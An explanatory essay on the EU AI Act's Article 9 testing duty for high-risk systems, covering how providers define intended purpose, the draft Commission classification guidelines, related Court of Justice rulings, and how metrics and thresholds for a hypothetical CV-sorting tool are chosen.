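# Testing high-risk AI systems against their intended purpose under the EU AI Act: what conformity testing can and cannot establish

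## The testing rule and the systems it covers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly to companies and public bodies in every member state. Its obligations increase with the risk a system poses, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet a set of requirements. The other two levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

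Article 9 of the Act requires the company or body responsible for a high-risk system to test it before release. The testing must ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". This duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

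### Which systems, and whose duty

A system can become high-risk through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU legislation on products such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by this legislation, or a safety component of one, and the legislation requires an outside body to assess that kind of product. Examples include AI in a surgical robot and, where toy law requires outside assessment, a component that stops a motorised toy before it injures a child.

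A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, including sorting job applications and scoring people's creditworthiness. A provider may conclude that its system falls within one of these areas but poses no significant risk of harm, and so is not high-risk. It must then document that assessment before release and register the system.

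The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that serve solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control fall outside this route unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider's stated purpose therefore helps determine both whether the testing rule applies and what the test must measure. The European Commission's May 2026 consultation draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers only classification. The Commission must still issue guidelines on the requirements themselves, including testing.

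The original text of the *EU AI Act* (2024) divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. A software firm that sells a tool for sorting CVs is a provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both. The Act covers providers that supply systems in the EU even if they charge nothing or are based elsewhere.

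The provider has the duty to test, which is sensible because it can still change the design. But the employer often knows more than the provider about who applies for its jobs and how its recruiters work.

### Article 9(6) to (8), phrase by phrase

The testing rule takes up three short paragraphs of the article on risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* page shows the version in force since 27 July 2026.

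Article 9(6) requires providers to test high-risk AI systems to identify "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". This testing is part of the continuous risk management process that Article 9 requires. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate those risks for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also consider risks found through monitoring after release, and adopt measures in response. They must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot remove. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

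Suppose the provider of a CV-sorting tool finds in testing that the tool wrongly rejects many people with gaps in their employment. The result can help the provider decide whether to retrain the model, send those applications to a human recruiter, or warn employers of the weakness. A single test at the end of development, run only to obtain a pass, would come too late for much of this.

The second sentence of paragraph 6 requires testing to ensure that systems perform consistently. The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Systems are therefore tested against the provider's own description. A test yields evidence about a system but does not by itself improve it, so the workable reading of "ensure" is that providers must act on what they find by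 repairing the system, narrowing its stated purpose, or holding it back.

The same sentence requires testing to ensure compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 15 contain them:

- Article 9 requires the risk management process just described, throughout the system's lifecycle.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system.
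- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, along with instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness (resilience to errors and faults) and cybersecurity (resilience to attacks).

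Measured scores are most directly relevant to Article 15. They help little with Article 11, where someone has to read the documentation to check that it is complete, or with Article 14, where the human overseer's behaviour matters as much as the software's. "Testing" in paragraph 6 must therefore include inspection and user trials as well as statistics, because otherwise it could not establish what the second half of the sentence requires.

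Paragraph 7 allows but does not require providers to include tests in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulation. Until July 2026, the scheme for such trials outside regulatory sandboxes (test programmes under an authority's supervision) covered only Annex III systems. The amendment extended it to most systems on the product route.

Paragraph 8 requires providers to test "as appropriate" during development and, in any event, before they place the system on the market or put it into service. It does not specify how many rounds of testing are needed, and it contains no express duty to repeat the tests after release.

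Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. A probabilistic threshold is the pass mark for that metric, such as no more than 5 percent. Defining both beforehand matters because a provider who has already seen the results could pick whichever metric makes the system look best. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the same model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Because the threshold is probabilistic, a system can pass and still reject some qualified applicants, and a provider that sets the threshold at 5 percent has decided to accept this. The Act contains no such numbers, so providers have to set and justify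 them.

### What "consistently" could mean

The Act does not define consistent performance, and Nolte and colleagues list this among the main legal uncertainties of Article 15, which also uses the word "consistently". The term has at least four plausible readings. A tool that sorts 1,000 job applicants into suitable and unsuitable and gets 900 right could satisfy one reading and fail another.

Consistency might mean the same result on repeated runs. If the tool has a random element, two runs over the same applications may each produce 100 errors, but on different people. Accuracy would be 90 percent both times, but 200 applicants would get opposite decisions in the two runs. Article 15(4) gives this reading some support because it requires resilience to "inconsistencies" that occur within the system.

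Consistency might instead mean performing similarly well across the cases that the intended purpose includes. A tool that is almost always right about conventional CVs but no better than chance on those of career changers can still be 90 percent accurate overall if career changers are rare.

A third reading concerns accuracy within groups of people. If the tool judges 95 percent of the 800 applicants under 50 correctly, but only 70 percent of the 200 older ones, the total correct is again 900 (760 plus 140). This reading has firmer support in the text. Nolte and colleagues infer from Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, that providers should measure accuracy both overall and separately for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used. Such measurements reveal differences between groups but don't determine how large a difference the law tolerates.

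The last reading, which Nolte and colleagues develop, is stability over time. They suggest measuring it through variance, which reflects how far a metric varies from its average over a period. A tool with quarterly accuracy of 90, 91, 89 and 90 percent has the same average as one with 97, 83, 95 and 85 percent, but the variance is 0.5 in the first case and 37 in the second (in squared percentage points). They note that some variation is unavoidable because it arises from data sampling and from the random starting values of a model's parameters. The standard therefore cannot require zero variance, and the acceptable amount depends on the context. They want technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle how to measure stability.

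Low variance is not enough, since a tool that is right 60 percent of the time every quarter is perfectly consistent. The thresholds in Article 9(8) have to set the required level of performance, and "consistently" then determines how far performance may vary from that level.

Two related texts favour the reading about time but don't rule out the others. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The European Union's *Recital 74* repeats this and links it to the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 15(1) is the stronger support, because a recital explains the reasons for a law and isn't binding as an article is. The Act doesn't define "lifecycle" either. It may mean the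 period in operation, or everything from design to retirement, though the Act mostly exempts development work before release.

On either meaning, the last test that Article 9(8) expressly requires comes before release, while the duty in Article 15(1) continues for as long as the system is in use. Providers can check the first three kinds of consistency on test data they already hold, but they have to treat the test result as a forecast for the fourth.

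### Passing, conforming and being safe

Different evidence is needed to show that a system passed its tests, that it conforms to the Act, and that it is safe, but people can easily mistake one claim for proof of the next.

A pass means that the system met the chosen thresholds on the chosen metrics for a particular set of cases. A system conforms only if it meets all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that it does. The CV tool could meet every threshold and still fail to conform because it keeps no logs, though the missing logs would not show that it had harmed anyone.

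The Act does not equate conformity with safety. Article 9(5) accepts that some risk will remain after all measures and requires only that it be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A conforming system can therefore still harm people. Lawmakers clearly foresaw this, because Article 82 empowers national market surveillance authorities to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

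### When the duties begin

The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III route and from 2 August 2028 to those on the product route. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In the recitals to the amending regulation, the lawmakers said they delayed the requirements mainly because the national authorities were late, as were the technical standards and other guidance that providers were supposed to rely on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was out, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

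Many systems will stay outside the rules even after these dates. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without undergoing the tests in Article 9. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

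The amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation into a part of Annex I to which Articles 9 to 15 do not directly apply. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Exactly how far the testing rule will apply on the product route is therefore still undecided.

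As of December 2026, the rule has not been enforced, so no authority has penalised a provider for a badly chosen threshold or ruled on how much variation "consistently" permits. Any account of how the rule will work has to rely on its wording, draft guidance and experience with comparable systems outside the Act's high-risk regime.

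## How the intended purpose is set

The wording of a system's intended purpose largely determines what its tests have to cover. Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the "specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies these in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

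### Whose intention counts, and where it appears

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in its documents. If an employer buys a CV-sorting tool hoping to use it to choose staff for redundancy, that use does not become part of the purpose. The private hopes of the provider's engineers don't count either. An authority can therefore establish the purpose by reading the documents, without investigating what anyone was thinking.

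Each document has different readers. Deployers receive the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires them to follow. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, which buyers do not normally see. Prospective buyers read the sales material, whose writers often work far from the engineers. The word "statements" probably extends the definition to spoken claims, such as a salesperson's promise during a demonstration. A provider that documents a modest use for the authorities but advertises an ambitious one has arguably specified both, although the Act has no rule on which document prevails in a conflict.

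Context means who uses the system, on whom, and for what decision. Conditions are the things that must hold for the system to work as promised, such as the language of the CVs or the training of the recruiters. Both determine which cases the test must include. If the purpose covers only CVs in German, the provider needs no French ones in its test data, but employers, as deployers, must then keep French CVs out of the tool.

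In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission says that the provider must assess a system's intended use before placing it on the market, whether or not anyone is using it yet. A change of purpose after release can require a new assessment.

### Foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require bad intent. Suppose the instructions tell recruiters to read each application before rejecting it, but a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon rejects everyone the tool has marked as unsuitable. That is misuse that any provider could have predicted. The same is true if the employer connects the tool to software that automatically emails a rejection to each of those applicants.

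Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but Article 9(2) still requires providers to estimate its risks. A provider therefore cannot ignore a danger just because its instructions forbid the behaviour that causes it.

Providers' duties are weaker for misuse than for intended use. The rules on performance and thresholds in Article 9(6) and (8) refer only to the intended purpose, so a system does not have to reach any particular level of performance when people misuse it. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which mentions only use in accordance with the intended purpose. Read literally, Article 9(2) requires providers to evaluate the risks of misuse but does not expressly require them to reduce those risks.

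A provider would be unwise to rely on this. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, and Article 14 requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise the risks of both intended use and misuse. Still, it matters considerably to the provider whether a use falls inside the purpose, where the system has to perform, or outside it, where the provider has to think about what could go wrong.

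### The provider chooses its own target

Under these provisions, the provider writes the intended purpose and then selects metrics and thresholds to suit it. This is awkward because the provider also has to pass the test.

A provider could make a failing system pass by narrowing its intended purpose. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 800 with conventional CVs and 200 with unusual ones, and a tool sorts 95 percent of the conventional CVs correctly but only 60 percent of the others. It gets 880 right, so its accuracy is 88 percent, below the provider's target of 90 percent. The provider could improve the tool, or it could rewrite the intended purpose to cover only conventional CVs, and the same software would pass at 95 percent. If employers continue to feed every CV into the tool, 120 applicants will still get a wrong result.

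Article 3(12) does not require the intended purpose to be ambitious or useful. There is still a good case for letting the provider write the purpose. The provider knows what data it trained the system on, what it left out and where the design is weak. It also has to test before release, when nobody can observe how customers use the system. An authority could write the purposes instead, but it would need a description for every kind of product and would always lag behind new products. Testing against everything a system can do would be even worse for software that can write, translate, summarise and rank, because its possible uses are endless.

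The rule also benefits buyers. An employer can compare the written purpose with its own vacancies before paying for a tool, and can point to it if the tool fails at something the provider promised.

The provider also has a commercial reason not to define the purpose too narrowly, since a tool whose stated purpose excludes unusual CVs is harder to sell. I wouldn't rely on this too much, though, because a bad purpose statement harms the rejected applicants, who don't buy the tool.

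### Three purpose statements for one hiring tool

How much the wording matters is easiest to see with a single product. Imagine a company that sells software for sorting job applications, and suppose it first writes this:

> The system helps organisations make better decisions about people.

A system can't be tested against this statement of intended purpose. The statement doesn't identify the decisions the system is meant for, so a tester can't tell a right output from a wrong one. It also doesn't identify the people the system will be used on, so the provider can't know whose applications to collect for a test. Read naturally, it covers promotion and dismissal as well, which would each need separate tests.

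The company's lawyers then propose a replacement:

> The system sorts complete English-language CVs in the provider's template, from applicants with no gaps in employment, for junior software jobs. A recruiter reads every application in full before viewing the result.

This purpose is easy to test, and the tool would probably do well. But employers buy such software to save reading time, and few recruiters will read everything before consulting the tool. Real applicants also have gaps in their employment and format their applications differently. Within days, most actual use would fall outside the purpose, and the test results would be accurate for a situation that rarely occurs. The provider would still have to evaluate the risks of this foreseeable misuse. And if its website promised to halve screening time, that promise would contradict the instructions, although both help define the purpose.

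A workable statement has to be specific enough to test and realistic enough for recruiters to follow:

> The system helps recruiters at employers in the EU with the first screening of applications for office and customer-service jobs. It reads CVs and application forms in English, French or German and compares them with the written job requirements the recruiter has entered. It marks each application as "suitable" or "unsuitable" for interview and lists any requirements it classifies as unmet. It is intended for all adult applicants, including people with career breaks, foreign qualifications or unusual CV layouts. Before rejecting anyone, a recruiter trained on the system checks the listed reasons against the application and can overrule the result. The system is not intended for automatic rejection, for senior management posts or for decisions about existing staff.

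From this, a provider can tell which languages, jobs and applicants belong in the test data. The recruiter's written requirements give it a reference point for a correct result. The purpose now expressly includes people with unusual CVs, so the provider can no longer leave them out, as it could in the earlier calculation. The human check takes a minute or two per rejection instead of a full reading, so a busy recruiter might do it. Some won't, so rejection without a check remains a foreseeable misuse that the provider has to evaluate.

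In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as the only thing that determines whether it falls under Annex III, and holds that human involvement cannot change that purpose. One of its examples is a tool that scores job applicants and produces lists such as a top five. The tool is high-risk because recruiters use its rankings as a primary input, even though they may override it.

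A small difference in function can change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The Commission compares two systems that write job descriptions. If a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications and the system only drafts the text, it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the system works out the necessary qualifications itself, or goes on to assess CVs against the description, the Commission would classify it as high-risk.

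### How the Court of Justice has read purpose in medical device law

No court has interpreted Article 3(12) yet, but similar wording appeared in the EU's old Medical Devices Directive, 93/42/EEC, which defined a device's intended purpose through the information the manufacturer supplied on the label, in the instructions or in promotional materials. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice under that directive show the consequences of such a definition.

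*Brain Products* (C-219/11), decided in 2012, concerned a system called ActiveTwo that records human brain activity. Its maker, BioSemi, sold it without certifying it as a medical device, and a competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical purposes. Brain Products had an argument under the medical devices directive, because one part of the definition of a medical device covered products for investigating "a physiological process" and did not mention medicine.

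The Court of Justice agreed with BioSemi that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, much sports equipment that measures bodily functions would need medical certification without good reason. A device's technical capacity for medical use was therefore not enough. The German court had asked what the definition meant, so the Court of Justice did not have to decide what happens when a manufacturer denies a use that its product plainly serves.

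In *Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, a French trade association and Philips France challenged a national rule requiring separate certification for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. Philips sold such software for intensive care and anaesthesia. If the software was a medical device that already carried the European CE marking, France could not require another certificate.

The Court examined the purpose of each of the software's functions. A function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses has a medical purpose, and software with that function is a medical device even if it does not act directly on the body. Software that only stores or transmits data is not a medical device, even when used in a hospital. If a program contains both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical modules fall under the directive.

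In *Snitem*, the Court examined what each function was meant to do for the doctor, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to rely on a vague label such as "hospital information system". The Court still considered the manufacturer's intention, rather than looking only at what the software could do. Both judgments suggest that a court applying the AI Act would also start with the provider's stated use, then check it against the functions the system actually offers. They are only a guide, since they interpret a different law that the EU has since replaced.

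The European Commission's draft guidelines depart from the module-by-module approach in one respect. They would treat several AI components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A provider could not avoid this by selling the part that reads CVs and the part that scores them as separate products. Separable functions that do not contribute to the high-risk use would not be part of that system.

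### The Commission's draft guidelines on purpose

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its draft classification guidelines for consultation. Under paragraphs 10 to 14, which deal with intended purpose in general, providers should describe a system's functions and uses without ambiguity, including every use if there are several. The provider makes the assessment, and the national market surveillance authorities supervise it.

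In paragraph 12, the European Commission asks providers to describe limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. It would not accept a bare exclusion of high-risk uses in the terms of service if the provider promotes them elsewhere. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

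A general office assistant's terms of service might prohibit hiring decisions while its advertising shows a manager using it to rank CVs. In this case the Commission's position follows easily from Article 3(12), because advertising is one of the listed sources and the provider has advertised the system for hiring. Terms of service are not on the list, although a provider can repeat them in its instructions, which are.

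A provider might include neither the prohibition nor the CV scene and advertise the assistant only "for every task in your business", without ever mentioning hiring. Under paragraph 12 the assistant would probably still count as a hiring tool, but here it becomes doubtful whether that result fits the definition.

### Can a broad description amount to an intention?

The argument for the Commission is that "every task" describes a use. Hiring is a task in most businesses, so an ordinary reader would take the slogan to include it. If silence about hiring were enough to avoid the rules, a provider could reduce its duties by writing vaguely, and the first of the three purpose statements above would be the safest to publish. The provider can avoid the rules by clearly excluding hiring and keeping to that exclusion in its sales material.

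However, Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, along with its *specific* context, and a slogan with no context specifies very little. The reference to foreseeable uses is also a problem, because Article 3(13) already covers uses that a provider can foresee but does not intend. If foreseeability helps to make a use part of the intended purpose, the distinction between the two definitions becomes less clear. There is also some tension within the draft, because in the part on recruitment the European Commission accepts that software for comparing business tenders does not become high-risk merely because it could theoretically assess a self-employed bidder.

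BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its consultation response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that the Commission's approach conflicts with Article 3(12) and would in effect abolish the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants the Commission to take contractual limits and acceptable-use policies into account, and to give examples of limits that are consistent enough. It adds that providers of general-purpose systems may be unable to see how their customers use those systems.

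The small developers represented in ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) take a milder position. They accept the demand for clear and coherent limits, but want confirmation that classification depends on the stated purpose and not on what an underlying model could theoretically do. Their typical case is a small firm that builds a narrow product on another company's large language model. ACT argues that if the firm describes its product carefully, the model's wider abilities should not make the product high-risk.

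CDT Europe, a digital rights group, pressed for a wider high-risk category. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the group thinks several exclusions in the draft rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III. The group also notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend such use, and asks the Commission to clarify when the deployer then takes on the provider's responsibilities. This supports the Commission's concern about unplanned high-risk uses, but does not defend treating them as uses the original provider intended.

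The disagreement affects who must test the system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that under Article 25, a user who puts a system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations. BSA would apply that rule and make the customer responsible. But if the original purpose already includes hiring, the customer has not changed it, and the original provider should have tested the system for hiring before selling it.

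On balance, the Commission's position is well supported when a provider's own examples or sales claims point to a high-risk use, but much weaker when it relies only on the breadth of the provider's claims and the foreseeability of high-risk use. A general claim could reasonably count as evidence of what the provider intends, alongside the product's functions and the rest of its documents, but treating it as conclusive would go further than the definition does.

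Many providers will write more exclusions. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies to avoid promoting high-risk uses in their sales and contract materials unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. These exclusions should make purpose statements clearer. A provider may also be able to leave the high-risk regime by editing all of its documents, without changing the software.

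The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. However, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, predicts that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it will need well-documented reasons.

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No sign of adoption had appeared by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not include the final guidelines in its list of the latest official developments on 24 November. Paragraph 12 may therefore still change.

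### Safety components: purpose or consequences

For AI built into regulated products, the provider's stated purpose is only part of the legal test. Under Article 3(14), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, a component counts as a safety component if it has a safety purpose or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

The provider has a good deal of control over the purpose test, because it writes the instructions and sales material that serve as evidence. It has less control over the failure test, for which an assessor would look at the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. The European Commission wrote its draft before the amendment became law but already applied both tests, with examples such as these:

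| AI component | Stated purpose | If it fails | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas monitor that can order a shutdown | Prevent danger | No need to ask | Yes, by purpose |
| Combustion control in a household gas appliance | Save energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, if the design allows it | Yes, by failure |
| Lift door timing and obstacle detection | Run the lift efficiently | Injury | Possibly, by failure |
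| Heating scheduler | Save energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Music recommendations in a toy | Suggest music | No danger | No |

The combustion control and the heating scheduler have the same stated purpose and differ only in the consequences of failure. Failure here includes wrong outputs, delays and gradual decline in performance, as well as complete breakdown. The Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger and does not count purely financial loss or damage to a company's reputation.

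BSA asked the Commission to accept a statement in the contract or product documentation as sufficient proof that a system has no safety function. Such a statement could settle the purpose test, but the failure test would still apply because a failure could still cause carbon monoxide to form. BSA also wants to exclude systems that cannot act directly on the equipment and whose outputs a person reviews. This exclusion is more plausible for a system that only gives advice, although an engineer who relies on a false all-clear may be in just as much danger.

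Annex III has no comparable failure test for hiring tools. A CV-sorting tool is high-risk because it is intended for use in hiring. If hiring were outside its intended purpose, wrongly rejecting thousands of people would not make it high-risk.

The failure test also affects what providers need to measure. The stated purpose of the combustion control is to save energy, so a provider that considered only that purpose would measure fuel consumption and might never test for carbon monoxide. Article 9(2) requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health and safety that arise even when people use the appliance as intended, so the test plan has to draw on the risk analysis as well as the purpose statement.

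## Turning the purpose into metrics and thresholds

The Act leaves metrics and thresholds to the provider, which must therefore turn a written description of the system's intended purpose into something it can measure, and then decide what result is good enough.

### From the purpose statement to a test plan

Deriving metrics and thresholds starts with Article 8(1), which requires high-risk systems to comply with the Act's requirements in light of their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission, *Article 8*). The workable purpose statement for the hiring tool describes a task, a population and the conditions of use, but not harms, which the provider has to take from its risk analysis under Article 9(2).

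| Step | Decision for the hiring tool | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark each application "suitable" or "unsuitable" against the written job requirements | Article 8(1) |
| Population | Adults applying for office and customer-service jobs, including people with career breaks or foreign qualifications | Article 10(3) |
| Conditions | Employers in the EU; applications in English, French or German; a trained recruiter checks each rejection | Article 10(4) |
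| Harms | Suitable people lose an interview, and some groups may lose more often than others | Article 9(2) |
| Metric | Share of suitable people the tool finds, overall and by group | Articles 9(8) and 15(1) |
| Pass mark | A minimum for that share | Articles 9(5) and 9(8) |
| Test set | Applications the model has not seen, with trustworthy labels | Article 10(3) and (4) |
| Report | Signed results in the technical file, accuracy figures in the instructions | Annex IV; Articles 13(3)(b) and 15(3) |

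Providers will often be tempted to choose a metric that is easy to measure and then define the purpose to fit it. A firm with ten years of hiring records, for example, can easily measure how well its tool reproduces those hiring decisions, and may then redefine the tool's purpose as reproducing them.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that machine learning researchers mostly evaluate models to compare them with one another, whereas the Act requires a system to be good enough for a particular use. They argue that the provider makes value judgements when it selects metrics, balances them, chooses the test data and sets the pass mark.

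### Accuracy, precision and recall

Take a test on 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable people. The tool shortlists 60 applicants, of whom 55 are suitable. A table of right and wrong results like this one is called a confusion matrix:

| | Tool marks "suitable" | Tool marks "unsuitable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 55 (true positives) | 45 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Unsuitable | 5 (false positives) | 895 (true negatives) | 900 |
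| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, here 55 out of 60, or 92 percent. Recall is the share of suitable people whom the tool shortlists, here 55 out of 100, or 55 percent. A provider could truthfully advertise the first two figures for a tool that misses 45 of the 100 people it is supposed to find.

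Accuracy is high here mainly because most applicants are unsuitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be 90 percent accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a medical example, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which never detected it could be about as accurate.

"Accuracy" in Article 15 means more than this metric. In its request for technical standards, the Commission explained that it means the system's capability to perform the task the provider designed it for, and warned against confusing it with statistical accuracy. A provider therefore can't satisfy Article 15 just by quoting the 95 percent.

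Tools of this kind usually calculate a score for each applicant and mark everyone above a cutoff as suitable. If the provider lowers the cutoff, the same model might shortlist 150 people, of whom 90 are suitable:

| Metric | What it measures | Strict cutoff | Lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results among all applicants | 95% | 93% |
| Precision | Suitable people among those shortlisted | 92% | 60% |
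| Recall | Shortlisted people among the suitable | 55% | 90% |
| False positive rate | Shortlisted people among the unsuitable | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of unsuitable people rejected | 77% | 92% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low | 69% | 72% |

The strict cutoff scores higher on accuracy and precision, and the lenient one scores higher on recall. Statistics can't determine which is better, because the two kinds of error harm different people. A false positive leads the employer to hold an unnecessary interview, while a false negative means a suitable applicant loses the chance of a job.

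A provider can make the judgement explicit by choosing a number, *U*, of unnecessary interviews that it considers as bad as one missed suitable applicant. The strict cutoff's errors are then as bad as 45*U* + 5 unnecessary interviews, and the lenient cutoff's are as bad as 10*U* + 60. The lenient cutoff is better whenever *U* is greater than 55/35, or about 1.6. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so a provider that relies on it has set *U* at 1, perhaps without noticing.

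Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss such a weight, but point out that it assumes the two harms can be compared. That assumption is controversial in medicine, where one of the harms may be a patient's death. It is less troubling in hiring, though people will still disagree about what the weight should be.

I think the Act gives a reason to put recall first. Article 9 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Wasting an employer's time is not one of these risks, but a wrongly rejected applicant may have a claim based on fundamental rights, particularly if the errors fall mostly on one group. Precision still matters, because recruiters will stop using a tool that sends them too many unsuitable people. But precision protects the employer, who can look after its own interests. A provider that tests only for precision doesn't measure how many suitable applicants the tool rejects.

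Combined scores can hide this choice. The F1 score belongs to a family in which a parameter, β, sets the relative importance of recall:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 0.5, which favours precision, the strict cutoff scores 81 percent and the other cutoff 64. With β at 2, the strict cutoff scores 60 percent and the other 82. A reader who sees only the final score would struggle to tell what the provider had decided about missed applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see an advantage in reporting the metrics separately, although the provider then has to set a pass mark for each.

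Another popular metric, AUROC, doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. It is useful for comparing models, but it is the same for both cutoffs in the table, so it can't show whether the version on sale misses 10 suitable people or 45.

The purpose statement also requires a recruiter to check each rejection. If recruiters reinstated 15 of the 45 missed applicants, the combined recall of the tool and recruiters would rise from 55 to 70 percent. The provider can claim the higher figure only if it has tested the tool with recruiters. Even then, it should report both figures, because checking 940 rejections at one or two minutes each takes 16 to 31 hours, and some recruiters will skip the checks.

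### Who says which applicants were suitable?

All of these figures assume that somebody knows which 100 applicants were suitable. A tester can't observe suitability directly, as they could height. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such things unobservable theoretical constructs and give socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as examples. A tester has to infer them from what can be observed, such as income or pupils' test scores. Construct validity is how well the resulting measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

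A measurement can be precise and still have poor construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system, which measured claimants' monthly income over a rolling one-month period. If an employer paid someone on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could count both salaries as one month's income and reduce the person's benefits. The system had the correct amount for each payment, but adding them together overstated the claimant's monthly income.

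For a hiring tool, the easiest evidence of suitability to obtain is recruiters' past decisions. Suppose recruiters invited 100 of 1,000 applicants to interview. All 100 were suitable, but the recruiters also turned away 30 suitable people because of career breaks. If the provider uses those decisions as the right answers, a tool that copies them exactly will score 100 percent on accuracy, precision and recall. Measured against the written job requirements, its recall is 77 percent (100 out of 130), because it misses the 30 suitable people with career breaks.

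A better tool that found all 130 suitable people would score worse on this test, because 30 of them would count as errors and its precision would be 77 percent. The test measures agreement with past recruiters, so a provider that selects models by this score will select for the recruiters' prejudices as well as their expertise.

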